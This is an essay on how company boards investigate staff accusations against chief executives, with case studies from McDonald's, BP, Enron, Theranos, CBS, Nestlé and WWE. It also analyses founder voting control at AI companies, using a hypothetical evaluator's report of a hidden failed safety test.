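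Critics also thought the scope was too narrow. thezvi reads the New Yorker article as showing that Taylor and Summers focused on whether Altman had committed a crime, looked for a way to acquit him, and never made the wider inquiry into his conduct that they had promised. He calls the investigation "mostly fake". That goes too far, because a sham review would hardly have needed dozens of interviews or a finding that the old directors were entitled to dismiss Altman. The complaint about scope is stronger, because OpenAI described the subject as the events surrounding the dismissal, which covers the old board's behaviour as much as Altman's. WilmerHale did look at other management and governance issues, but OpenAI published no specific finding on any of them.

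The best defence of the review is that WilmerHale is an experienced outside firm, and that Taylor and Summers, who had not been involved in the dispute, heard its findings several times. They could question the lawyers directly before deciding, so it is fair to say they didn't need a written report themselves. But a director who joined later, with no report to read, has to judge a new accusation against Altman without knowing what WilmerHale concluded about the old ones.

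Some board members told the New Yorker that continuing doubts about the review could lead to "a need for another investigation". A new inquiry could use the sworn testimony that Sutskever, Mira Murati, Toner and McCauley gave for the Musk trial, which WilmerHale didn't have, but it would also rely on older memories. Farrow noted that shareholders could demand the underlying records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. OpenAI might answer that the special committee belonged to its nonprofit parent, which has no shareholders. Even a successful demand might produce little, since oral briefings leave few records.

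### McDonald's and Steve Easterbrook

In October 2019 the board of McDonald's learned that its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, might be having a relationship with an employee. The company forbids relationships between managers and their direct or indirect reports. Outside lawyers interviewed Easterbrook and the employee. Both said the relationship was consensual, had lasted a few weeks and had consisted of messages and video calls. Easterbrook also said he had never had a sexual relationship with any employee. The lawyers searched his phone and found nothing to contradict him.

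The directors dismissed him at the start of November. They treated the dismissal as "without cause", so he kept shares and severance pay worth tens of millions of dollars.

The following July, McDonald's received an anonymous tip alleging that Easterbrook had had a sexual relationship with another employee. This time investigators searched his email account on the company's servers. According to the lawsuit McDonald's filed against him in August 2020, they found dozens of explicit photographs and videos of women, some of them employees, which he had sent from his work account to a personal one. He had apparently deleted the messages from his phone without realising that copies remained on the server. McDonald's concluded that he had had physical relationships with three employees in the year before his dismissal and had approved a large grant of shares to one of them.

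Easterbrook's lawyers argued that McDonald's couldn't complain of being deceived, because the evidence had been on its own servers when it agreed to his severance. The court let the case go ahead, but the argument is still a strong criticism of the first inquiry, which missed that evidence. Easterbrook settled in December 2021 by returning cash and shares then worth more than $105 million.

The first investigation had some merit because it established a breach of policy within weeks, which led the board to remove a successful chief executive. A longer inquiry would have left him in charge for longer. But the lawyers mistakenly treated two matching accounts as confirmation when both people had reasons to play the relationship down, and then checked those accounts against a device that one of them controlled. The board could have dismissed him immediately and delayed the decision about his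 severance until someone had searched the servers.

### BP and Bernard Looney

In May 2022, BP's board received anonymous allegations about chief executive Bernard Looney's personal relationships with colleagues and reviewed them with help from outside lawyers. Looney disclosed a small number of relationships from before he became chief executive. The board found no breach of BP's code of conduct, but asked him for assurances about his past relationships and future behaviour, which he gave in July.

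BP received more allegations of this kind in 2023 and began a second investigation, again with outside lawyers. Looney resigned on 12 September, accepting that he had not been fully transparent and had not disclosed some relationships. In December the directors concluded that he had knowingly misled them. They changed his resignation into a dismissal for serious misconduct, and he lost up to £32.4 million in pay and shares.

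The first inquiry had relied on Looney for the most important fact, the number of relationships. BP's public statements about the inquiry describe his disclosures and assurances but no search of his messages. The board may reasonably have wanted to avoid such an intrusive search, since an adult's past relationships are mostly private and the directors had only an unsigned accusation.

Asking Looney for assurances helped the directors even though the assurances were false. Because he had committed himself to an account, they later needed only to show that it was incomplete, and didn't have to decide how bad each relationship had been. Directors investigating the evaluator's report could likewise ask the chief executive to list in writing every safety result that management had left out of a briefing in the past year.

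### What the successful inquiries had in common

| Inquiry | Main evidence | Whose word it accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, 2019 | Interviews and the chief executive's phone | Easterbrook and the employee | One relationship, without physical contact |
| McDonald's, 2020 | Emails on the company's servers | Nobody's, for the main facts | Three physical relationships |
| BP, 2022 | Looney's disclosures | Looney | No breach of the code |
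| BP, 2023 | New allegations, compared with his earlier assurances | Looney, once he admitted the omissions | He knowingly misled the board |
| WilmerHale for OpenAI, 2023–24 | Dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents | Not disclosed | A breakdown in trust; removal not mandated |

McDonald's and BP had also used outside lawyers in their first inquiries, so hiring them wasn't what made the difference. This weakens the argument that WilmerHale's review must have been adequate because the firm was independent. Independent lawyers can still accept a false answer if their client asks a narrow question and nobody looks for records that could disprove the answer.

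The later inquiries succeeded when they could check what the chief executive had said against something he didn't control, which was a server at McDonald's and a new set of allegations at BP. At both companies, someone was also willing to report again after the first attempt had missed the most serious facts. Nestlé also needed a second inquiry before it dismissed its chief executive in 2025.

These cases make first inquiries look worse than they probably are. A first inquiry that finds the truth seldom leads to a second, so this comparison leaves it out. The second teams also had an easier job because they knew more about what to look for and, at McDonald's, because the accused no longer ran the company. But a first inquiry that misses the truth also goes unnoticed if nobody complains again.

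All four inquiries concerned relationships, which tend to leave photographs and messages. A deleted safety test also leaves records. An investigator who accepts the head of testing's word that the test was faulty, instead of checking those records, makes much the same mistake as McDonald's did in 2019.

### When oral findings make sense

Directors sometimes have good reasons not to want a written report. Musk first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eight days before the company announced WilmerHale's findings. His lawyers would have asked for a report, and OpenAI couldn't have been sure that privilege would protect all of it. Written reports also leak. A frank account of who said what about Altman could have exposed witnesses who still worked for him, and a report that criticised him on disputed evidence could have led to another lawsuit. Lawyers who expect strangers to read their report may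 write so cautiously that the directors learn less from it than they would from an hour's conversation with the lawyers.

For the evaluator, the danger to witnesses is the most serious of these. If only six people knew about the failed test, a detailed report could identify the evaluator as easily as the original accusation. Farrow has suggested stricter requirements for written public records of such investigations, which would stop boards from hiding an inconvenient result but also give witnesses another reason to keep quiet.

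Most of these problems justify restricting a report's circulation and omitting some material, but they don't justify having no report. WilmerHale could have written down its findings of fact, without witnesses' names, and given its legal advice and the most sensitive evidence orally. The committee's lawyer could have kept the only copy and recorded which directors had read it. Each new director would then have started with the same information, and nobody, including the accused, could later have misled them about the findings.

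The directors could also publish more without identifying a witness. For each main accusation, they could say whether the investigators confirmed it, rejected it or couldn't decide. In the evaluator's case, they could state in one sentence whether the investigators found that the chief executive had ordered staff to remove a failed test from the directors' briefing.

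## Boards outside AI that ignored or acted on staff accusations

McDonald's and BP removed their chief executives over personal relationships, and the accusations at CBS and Nestlé also concerned the chief executive's personal conduct. The evaluator's report is more directly about the business, since it concerns a chief executive who deceived the directors about the safety of the main product. Employees at Enron and Theranos also gave warnings about the business.

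### Warnings about the core business

Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy trader Enron, wrote to its chairman, Kenneth Lay, on 15 August 2001. The chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had resigned the day before, and Lay was taking over his job. Watkins had found that Enron was using its own shares to cover losses on its investments. Time's *What Did They Know And...When Did They Know It?* reports that two of those investments had lost 98% and more than 80% of their value. As far as Watkins could tell, the losses weren't in the public accounts. She hadn't gone to Skilling because she feared for her job.

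Her first letter was unsigned, but she soon identified herself and met Lay. According to a U.S. congressional hearing, she also told the head of human resources, a company lawyer, a partner at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the managing partner of its law firm, Vinson & Elkins. On 21 August, the Andersen partner wrote a file memo that *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002) lists among its course documents. Within a week, the warning had reached Enron's chairman and its auditor. None of the people she told was an independent director.

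At Enron, Lay asked Vinson & Elkins to investigate, with help from Andersen. Watkins had warned him that the law firm had a conflict because it had advised on some of the deals. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported her later testimony that the two firms were "reviewing their own work". According to Fox News, two congressmen who examined the review said that senior Enron officials had told the lawyers not to second-guess the accounting advice or analyse the deals in detail. With those limits, the lawyers could hardly have confirmed her accusation. They called the deals "creative and aggressive" but saw no technical impropriety, as CNN/Money (2002) reported, and advised against a wider inquiry.

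The lawyers sent their findings to Enron's general counsel on 15 October. The next day Enron announced a large quarterly loss, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

One of the lawyers, Max Hendrick, defended the review at Skilling and Lay's criminal trial. He testified that it took a month and that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and footnotes in financial reports, according to Graczyk's *Outside law firm probed complaints*. Companies disclose deals like these in footnotes, so that part of her case was easy to check, although gossip is a fair reason for caution. A committee of directors later checked it with a different law firm. Its *Report of Investigation* supported her analysis of the share-backed deals, but it came out in February 2002, two months after Enron went bankrupt.

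Sending Watkins's letter to the whole board might not have saved Enron. The directors had allowed the finance chief to run partnerships that traded with the company, and the U.S. Senate's *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* lists red flags they already knew about in an appendix. To accept Watkins's analysis, they would have had to admit that they had approved some of what she complained about.

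At Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, board member George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, heard the accusation from his grandson Tyler Shultz, who worked in the company's laboratories. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos, describes one of Tyler's discoveries in *Bad Blood* (2018). In an experiment with the company's syphilis test, the machines detected 65% of the known positive samples on the first run and 80% on the second, but the company's report on the test gave the figure as 95%.

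Tyler Shultz emailed his concerns to the founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, in April 2014. Her deputy sent a contemptuous reply, and Shultz resigned. He had also written to New York's health department under a false name, describing how Theranos handled a compulsory quality check, and an official had replied that it sounded like cheating. He told his grandfather, George Shultz, and a colleague, Erika Cheung, came to dinner and described what she had seen, but his grandfather believed Holmes.

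George Shultz, a Theranos director, was in his nineties and had no training in laboratory medicine, so he couldn't have judged the tests himself. But he could have asked an outside laboratory to compare Theranos's results with its own. Hearing from two first-hand witnesses, one of them his grandson, should have been enough to make him do that.

Tyler Shultz became a source for Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in October 2015. Theranos's lawyers had confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees. Cheung wrote to the federal regulator of laboratories, whose inspectors found serious problems. Theranos closed in 2018, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

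An earlier Theranos board had come much closer to acting. Carreyrou writes that in 2008 two executives told a director that Holmes was giving the board exaggerated revenue forecasts. The directors decided to replace her and called her in to tell her. After two hours with her, they changed their minds, and she soon fired both executives.

### Accusations of personal misconduct

In July and September 2018, the New Yorker published accounts from twelve women who said that Les Moonves, the chief executive of the American broadcaster CBS, had sexually harassed or assaulted them. He denied any non-consensual encounters. According to the New York Times, which saw a draft report by CBS's outside lawyers, a doctor had told CBS board member Arnold Kopelson in 2007 that Moonves had assaulted her, and Kopelson had answered that the incident was old and trivial.

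CBS had more warnings shortly before the articles appeared. New York's attorney general later found that a Los Angeles police captain had told CBS executives in November 2017 about a confidential complaint against Moonves, and that they had concealed it. In January 2018, after the directors heard rumours that reporters were investigating Moonves, a lawyer acting for them questioned him by telephone, but the directors did not pursue the matter further.

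CBS's directors kept Moonves in charge even after the first article about the accusations against him. They were then in a legal fight with the company's controlling shareholder, and Moonves was leading their side. They turned against him in September. By then, the New York Times reported, they had learned that he had been trying to find acting work for one accuser and hadn't told them about his dealings with her manager. He resigned 44 days after the first article, and the board later refused him $120 million in severance.

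Nestlé was the only one of these four companies where a hotline report led to a dismissal. In May 2025 someone used the company's hotline, Speak Up, to accuse the chief executive, Laurent Freixe, of favouritism and of having a relationship with a marketing executive who reported to him (Patrick and Wallace, 2025, *Nestlé CEO's unraveling started with a tip to an employee hotline*).

An outside vendor runs Nestlé's reporting system, Speak Up, and a regional compliance officer normally assesses each report first. Nestlé has 11 criteria for sending a case to compliance staff at headquarters, and one is the involvement of an executive board member, according to Swissinfo's *Whistleblowing platform led to dismissal of Nestlé CEO*. Such a rule is useful because the company received 3,218 reports in 2024, about nine a day. The rule still sends an accusation against the chief executive to people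 who work for him, although the directors did receive the one against Nestlé's chief executive.

An internal inquiry overseen by Nestlé's board found no evidence that Freixe, the chief executive, had a relationship with an employee. According to CFO Dive, finance chief Anna Manz later said that more reports then arrived with slightly different allegations and information. In July a Swiss financial blog published the story, and the chairman received a letter about it. The board began a second, broader inquiry with the law firm Bär & Karrer. The Independent's *More details emerge about Nestlé CEO's 'inappropriate relationship' with employee* reports that the board dismissed Freixe on 1 September without an exit package, though he had denied the relationship throughout.

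Nestlé told reporters that its board had "acted immediately". The board did open a first inquiry immediately, but that inquiry may not have been very thorough. Goswami (2025), in *Nestlé's CFO acknowledges board waited to launch deeper CEO probe*, calls it "apparently cursory" and points out that the directors had reasons to want it to find no wrongdoing. The chairman, Paul Bulcke, had played a large part in choosing Freixe as chief executive, and the share price had risen 30% from its winter low. Bulcke and the lead independent director, Pablo Isla, also oversaw the later investigation that led to Freixe's dismissal, according to Nestlé (2025). Bulcke stepped down early as chairman, a month after Freixe left.

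The November 2026 crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia looks similar, but no published account mentions a staff report to its directors. According to AsiaOne's *Ex-Nvidia CEO misled top lawyer on affair with Chinese businesswoman, sources say* (2026), reporters' questions alerted senior staff to chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of a customer, and he told them, including the general counsel, that his dealings with her were ordinary business. Hanson's *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had Third Affair; Nvidia Exit Caps Week of Scandal* (2026) recounts that people who had worked at Nvidia described a second relationship to the New York Times. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The directors apparently had no staff accusation to ignore or act on, so the case can't help with this comparison.

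### The four cases compared

| | Enron | Theranos | CBS | Nestlé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | False accounting | Unreliable blood tests | Sexual harassment and assault | Undisclosed relationship and favouritism |
| Who reported | A vice-president | A junior laboratory employee, then a colleague | A doctor outside the company; later, women speaking to the press | Anonymous users of the hotline |
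| Route | Unsigned letter, then a meeting | Email, then private conversations | Private conversation | Hotline; later also a letter to the chairman |
| First recipient | The chairman, who was also becoming chief executive | The chief executive | One director | Compliance staff, under the usual procedure |
| Evidence at the start | Analysis of specific deals | Test results and first-hand accounts | One woman's account | A tip |
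| Board's response | None before the losses became public | None before the press reports | None for 11 years; the chief executive left 44 days after the first article | Dismissal in under four months |
| What forced the outcome | Losses that Enron could no longer hide | Press reports and federal inspectors | Press reports, then the discovery that he had withheld information | More reports, a second inquiry and possibly the blog |

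These results depended more on who received the accusation than on the strength of the evidence. Watkins and Tyler Shultz offered much stronger evidence at the start than Nestlé's first tipster apparently did, but Watkins wrote to a chairman whose own company's accounts were in question, and Shultz wrote to the person responsible for the tests. Bypassing the chief executive wasn't enough by itself, since directors at Theranos and CBS heard accusations directly and did nothing.

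### Easy to prove and cheap to punish

Boards might find it easier to act on personal misconduct than on deception about the core product. Nestlé's directors only had to establish that Freixe had a relationship he hadn't declared. At Enron, even a competent and honest investigator would have had to work through complicated accounting, and the lawyers could fall back on the "technical standpoint".

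Nestlé also had little to lose by removing Freixe. Its directors had already been planning for his succession because he was 63, and they announced his replacement the same day. The company didn't have to withdraw a product or correct its accounts. Enron's directors, by contrast, would have had to restate the company's earnings if they had accepted Watkins's analysis. That would have lowered the share price, on which the disputed deals depended. A board that finds a failed safety test may likewise have to delay the product that funds the rest of the company.

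CBS is the best evidence against this explanation. The accusations against Moonves were much graver than those against Freixe, yet the CBS board kept him until press reports and his own lack of candour made keeping him too difficult. Jes Staley kept his job at Barclays after trying to unmask an anonymous letter-writer, and the founder of the wrestling company WWE returned within six months of leaving over alleged misconduct. Boards don't reliably punish personal misconduct when they think they need the person.

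Some of the dismissals that seem to support the explanation may also have had other causes. Goswami cites a count of at least 14 chief executives dismissed over apparently consensual affairs since 2016, often when the business was also struggling or the executive had misused company money. The corporate-governance scholar Ann Lipton told him that she tends to assume there are other reasons in some of these cases. If she is right, directors can use an affair as a convenient reason to remove someone they already wanted to replace. This doesn't fit Nestlé well, because its directors seem to have wanted to keep Freixe when the first report arrived.

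Whether the chief executive lied outright to the directors may matter more than whether the misconduct was personal, since directors can't do their job if they can't believe the chief executive. A Nestlé spokesperson told Swissinfo that Freixe lost his job for failing to report the relationship, not for having it. CBS's directors supported Moonves through the first accusations but withdrew that support when they learned what he had kept from them. BP's board concluded that Bernard Looney had knowingly misled it.

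The evaluator's accusation is also about a lie to the directors, which is another reason for the report to focus on the two drafts of the briefing rather than on whether the model is safe.

Even a simple factual claim does no good unless someone checks it. Comparing the syphilis results was no harder than comparing two drafts of a briefing, but George Shultz relied on Elizabeth Holmes instead. Theranos's board in 2008 believed the accusation against Holmes, then let her talk it out of its decision to remove her as chief executive. The board should have heard from her before deciding, and checked her answers with someone else before changing its mind.

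### The cases that nobody hears about

Enron and Theranos are well documented because they ended in criminal trials. A board that quietly corrects its chief executive leaves no trial record, so published cases make boards look worse than they are. They may also exaggerate the difference between personal misconduct and deception about a product.

Suppose boards receive 100 true accusations about chief executives' affairs and 100 about hidden test results, and handle half of each properly. Suppose also that half the failures of each kind become public. A listed company that removes its chief executive over an affair has to announce the departure, and the reason often comes out, but directors who discover a hidden test result can restore it, delay the launch and tell nobody outside the company.

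| | Personal misconduct | Deception about the product |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations handled properly | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, cases that become public | 40 | 5 |
| Accusations handled badly | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, cases that become public | 25 | 25 |
| Apparent success rate | 62% | 17% |

Boards in this example deal equally well with both kinds of accusation, but an outsider would conclude that they are more than three times as good at dealing with affairs. The real difference could be larger or smaller than the published cases suggest. The arguments about proof and cost are still reasonable, but we can't tell from four famous cases how much they matter.

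False accusations are even harder to find. A board that handles one well, by investigating it, clearing the chief executive and protecting the reporter, has no reason to publicize the case. The letters about Staley, whose allegations Barclays' investigators found unsubstantiated, became famous because he searched for an author. Watkins's letter looks more convincing now because readers know that Enron collapsed. In August 2001 it was one employee's analysis, and Lay could reasonably have doubted it. He had much less excuse for giving the review to firms that had worked on the deals.

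Comparing two decisions by the same board avoids some of this difficulty. Nestlé's directors considered accusations against Freixe twice within a few months and reached opposite conclusions. The second time they had more reports and used outside lawyers, and the public accounts don't show which mattered more. If the later reporters had assumed the first inquiry settled the matter, Freixe might well have kept his job. A board that closes a case for lack of evidence should therefore keep the file, tell the reporter through the hotline that it will consider new information, and compare any later report with the first.

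## Voting control and other limits on a board's power to act

Laurent Freixe couldn't reverse his dismissal by Nestlé's directors because he controlled few of the company's shareholder votes. At some AI companies, the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes. If the directors of such a company compared the two drafts of the briefing and concluded that the chief executive had hidden a failed test, they could still vote for dismissal, but the chief executive might be able to replace them the same day.

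### How a controlling shareholder defeats a board

Under Delaware law, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason. Unless the company's charter forbids it, they can do this without a meeting by signing a written consent that records the decision. A shareholder who holds a majority can act alone, and the directors may learn of their removal only afterwards. The same document can fill the empty seats and change the bylaws, for example to require a unanimous board vote to dismiss the chief executive.

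A dismissed chief executive who is also the controlling shareholder can regain the job by electing directors who support their return. Directors know this, and some will settle for a promise of better briefings because they expect to lose a fight over dismissal. Voting control can therefore protect a chief executive who never uses it.

The law places some limits on controlling shareholders. In a 2024 ruling on the retailer Sears Hometown, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that they must act in good faith and not knowingly harm the company when they remove directors or change bylaws. But it found that Edward Lampert had met this standard when he removed two directors to stop them from liquidating the business, because he honestly believed their plan would destroy value. A chief executive who honestly believes a model is safe could make a similar argument. The ruling also came almost five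 years after the removals. A ruling that slow would not help directors trying to stop a launch planned for the following week.

### Ten votes for one share

Founders usually keep control by holding super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, most often ten. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, and these are all the ten-vote shares, the founder's part of the vote is:

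10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*)

If a founder owns 135 of a company's 1,000 shares, and each of those shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one, the founder has 1,350 votes and the other shareholders have 865. The founder then holds about 61% of the votes with 13.5% of the shares. Even if every other shareholder believed the evaluator and voted against the founder, the founder would still win.

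A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, keeps a majority of the votes until their holding falls to one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%. If other people also hold ten-vote shares, as early investors and relatives often do, the founder needs a larger holding to keep a majority.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The worked example closely matches Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta. His holding of about 13.5% gives him roughly 61% of the votes, according to the company's recent filings, and he is both chairman and chief executive. Meta's charter allows shareholders to act by written consent as long as the ten-vote shares carry a majority of the votes. The directors could lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could use written consent to lawfully replace them the same day.

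Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has ten-vote shares, one-vote shares and shares with no vote. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half the votes, but neither has a majority alone. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, holds very few, so he couldn't overrule the directors himself. If the evaluator's report accused him, the founders could back the directors. If the founders sided with Pichai, they would have to agree with each other. They would also have to call a shareholders' meeting, because Alphabet's charter forbids shareholders to act by written consent. The wait for the meeting would give the directors some time to explain themselves.

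Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is more like Zuckerberg's. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, so an xAI evaluator's accusation against Musk would now go to SpaceX's directors. Before the merger, Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes, according to a filing with the Federal Communications Commission. SpaceX issued its final prospectus on 12 June, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and Musk kept majority control after the listing. Delaware's rules on removing directors don't apply to SpaceX because it is a Texas company, but in either state a chief executive with most of the votes can decide who is elected to the board.

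Controlling votes are a problem for the evaluator when the accused chief executive holds them, or when the person who does is determined to keep the accused in the job. They don't always protect the chief executive, since at CBS the controlling shareholder opposed Les Moonves.

### Vince McMahon's return to WWE

The board of the wrestling company WWE handled an anonymous report fairly well, but the accused controlled the shareholder vote. On 30 March 2022, the directors received an anonymous email about Vince McMahon, the chairman and chief executive. The writer said that McMahon had been in a sexual relationship with a friend of the writer's, a former paralegal at the company, and had doubled her salary. More emails followed, and the directors learned that McMahon had agreed to pay her $3 million for her silence.

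The board opened an inquiry in April, using outside lawyers. The Wall Street Journal reported the inquiry on 15 June, and two days later McMahon stepped back from his two posts while it continued. His daughter Stephanie took over, but he stayed in charge of the wrestling storylines. In July the newspaper reported that he had agreed to pay more than $12 million to four women over 16 years, and on 22 July he retired. WWE found $19.6 million of payments by McMahon that it should have recorded in its accounts. The special committee finished its work that autumn.

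But McMahon kept his shares when he gave up his posts. He owned a little under 40% of WWE but held about 81% of the votes, because he had shares that carried ten votes each.

In December 2022 McMahon wrote to the directors asking to return as executive chairman and lead a possible sale of the company. They replied unanimously on 27 December that his return would not be in shareholders' interests. In early January 2023 he said he would not support a sale or a new broadcasting deal unless he was back in charge. He then used a written consent to remove three directors and elect himself and two former WWE executives. Two more directors resigned, including Man Jit Singh, who had led the inquiry. On 10 January the new board unanimously made McMahon executive chairman, and Stephanie McMahon resigned the same day.

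McMahon argued that he was acting for all the shareholders, and they did gain. The share price rose on his return, and within months WWE had agreed to merge with the fighting business UFC at a good price. An investor could reasonably have been pleased, but these gains didn't settle the question the directors had been judging, which was whether he should run the company after what they had learned about him.

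Later findings supported them. In January 2025 the SEC found that McMahon had signed two settlement agreements, for $3 million and $7.5 million, on behalf of himself and WWE without telling the board, the company's lawyers or its auditor. He paid a $400,000 penalty and repaid WWE about $1.3 million, without admitting or denying the findings. He had already left again in January 2024, resigning the day after the former paralegal, Janel Grant, sued him for sexual assault and trafficking, which he denied.

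A better investigation would not have kept McMahon out, because he didn't need to persuade anyone that the first one was wrong.

### Anthropic's founders and the trust

Anthropic's October 2026 filing describes a division of control that would stop one founder from doing what McMahon did. Seven co-founders own a company, Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions. Issuing more stock can't dilute that share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outside trustees, has a separate right to elect and remove most of the directors. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three.

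The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can decide how the special share votes. If they can't form a majority, it votes the way ordinary shareholders do. The founders' control ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, so it could outlast Dario Amodei's time as chief executive by decades. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give up 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the special share votes.

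Once the founders' share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that companies once used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers. Staggered terms give directors time to finish an investigation that angers shareholders, but shareholders also need longer to vote out directors who ignored one.

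If Dario Amodei were the accused, several groups would have some power over him:

- The board could dismiss him as chief executive. With every seat filled and everyone voting, the trust's four directors could do it against the wishes of the other three.
- The trust could replace directors who refused to act, but it can't dismiss him itself.
- Four of the other founders could decline to re-elect him as a director. He would still be chief executive until the board decided otherwise.
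- Ordinary shareholders could do very little unless the founders were deadlocked.

In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that the company's governance body could dismiss him at any time, according to IT之家's *AI巨头CEO自曝：公司治理机构可随时解雇我* (2026). If he meant the board, he was right about its legal power. The filing makes his claim more credible than the same claim from Zuckerberg would be, because Amodei's allies can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's four directors.

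They may still have some influence over one of the four. When the trust picks a particular "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. This is probably part of what Mowshowitz meant when he wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Most Nasdaq companies need independent directors to choose board candidates, but the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt.

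That seat could decide a close vote. If the trust's other three directors want to dismiss the chief executive and the three whom the founders helped elect do not, the designated director breaks the tie. If the trust wanted to replace a designated director who wavered, the accused chief executive's sister could help send that choice to his employees, who may know nothing of the evidence. To prevent this, Anthropic could require her to step aside from any nomination connected to an accusation against her brother.

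If one of the four seats were empty, the trust's directors would be one vote short. The board still had a vacancy in late October, before the shares were listed.

The evaluator at least now has more obvious people to write to. Reed Hastings is the lead independent director, and Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell make up a new safety and risk committee. The trust elected all three. The exemption for controlled companies doesn't extend to the audit committee, so Anthropic must still fill that committee with independent directors.

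How well the trust's directors would use their powers depends a good deal on who they are. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", referring to the trustees. The point applies equally to the directors they choose.

### Staff and suppliers as a second electorate

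No founder has voting control at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company, and Sam Altman can't replace them on his own. The board dismissed him in 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them.

| Company | Who controls the general vote | Whether that vote elects a board majority | Who could make a dismissal last |
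|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Yes | Nobody, without Zuckerberg's consent |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | Yes | The directors, unless both founders object |
| SpaceX | Musk | Yes | Nobody, without Musk's consent |
| Anthropic | Seven founders | No, three seats of seven | The trust's directors, if all four seats are filled and they agree |
| OpenAI | No founder | The Foundation appoints the whole board | The directors, if enough staff and investors accept it |

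Vince McMahon controlled enough votes to change WWE's board with his signature alone. Sam Altman's supporters pressed OpenAI's board to reinstate him with a letter signed by more than 700 employees. Employees can change their minds when they see evidence, so OpenAI's directors have a chance to persuade the people who could overrule them, which WWE's directors never had.

Anthropic's directors could face the same kind of revolt, regardless of the trust's legal rights. They also have to consider suppliers. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in non-voting shares, but some suppliers have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner cautions that nobody has shown a supplier using such rights to pressure the company.

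Financial commitments put pressure on a board considering whether to delay a model. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 come to about $70.7 billion, or $194 million a day. Most of that falls due whether or not the model is on sale, so during a three-week delay the company would owe about $4 billion with less new revenue to pay it. The company could afford that, since its share offering raised about $117 billion, but a year's delay might be much harder.

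### The case for founder control

Founders who ask for extra votes usually say they need protection from investors who want quick profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic had such protection in mind. The argument is stronger for an AI company than for most, because a chief executive who holds back a dangerous model will lose sales to competitors, and shareholders may want someone less careful. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that the usual ways of holding directors accountable all push them to put shareholders' financial interests first, even though the public bears much of the risk from AI.

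An accusation could even be part of such a campaign. Investors who wanted faster launches might encourage a disgruntled employee to accuse a cautious founder of hiding something, and a nervous board might act too soon. A founder with 61% of the votes would stay in charge even if the board did.

Investors don't seem to lose money on these companies either. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with the most promising companies can demand the best terms, including extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the returns. The figures also don't measure whether those founders told their directors the truth.

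The main weakness of the defence is that it justifies protecting the company only from impatient shareholders, while a founder with most of the votes is also protected from the board. A company can have the first protection without the second. Anthropic's founders can outvote every outside investor on general matters, yet they can't remove the directors whom the trust elects. Zuckerberg has both kinds of protection. It is hard to see why a cautious founder would need protection from the board, unless the independent directors were likely to sacrifice safety for profit.

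Founder control also depends on trust in particular people. Anthropic's filing describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but a credible report that one of them deceived the board would be evidence against it. The people who hold the votes would then be judging whether they themselves are fit to hold them.

### What directors can still do

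Directors who can't make a chief executive's dismissal last can still make the misconduct harder to continue, most simply by refusing an approval. If the company's safety framework requires the board to review a launch, independent directors who hold a majority of seats can withhold their agreement until they have seen the failed test. They can also refuse to sign the annual report, which at a listed American company needs the signatures of a majority of directors. A controlling shareholder can replace them with people who will sign, but must do so publicly and find candidates willing to serve.

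Anonymous reporting to the board works less well if the board has no formal part in deciding whether to launch a model. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to the chief executive or someone he designates, although the Safety and Security Committee can step in. Stokel-Walker adds that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Directors should settle who makes that decision before anyone is accused.

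A bolder option is to issue new shares to dilute the controlling shareholder's votes. CBS's directors tried this in 2018, with a plan that would have cut their controlling shareholder from about 79% of the votes to about 17%. Before they could carry it out, she changed the bylaws to require a 90% board majority for such a step, and the court refused to stop her from intervening. The two sides settled before a court decided whether the plan was legal, so this option is unreliable when a launch is ten days away.

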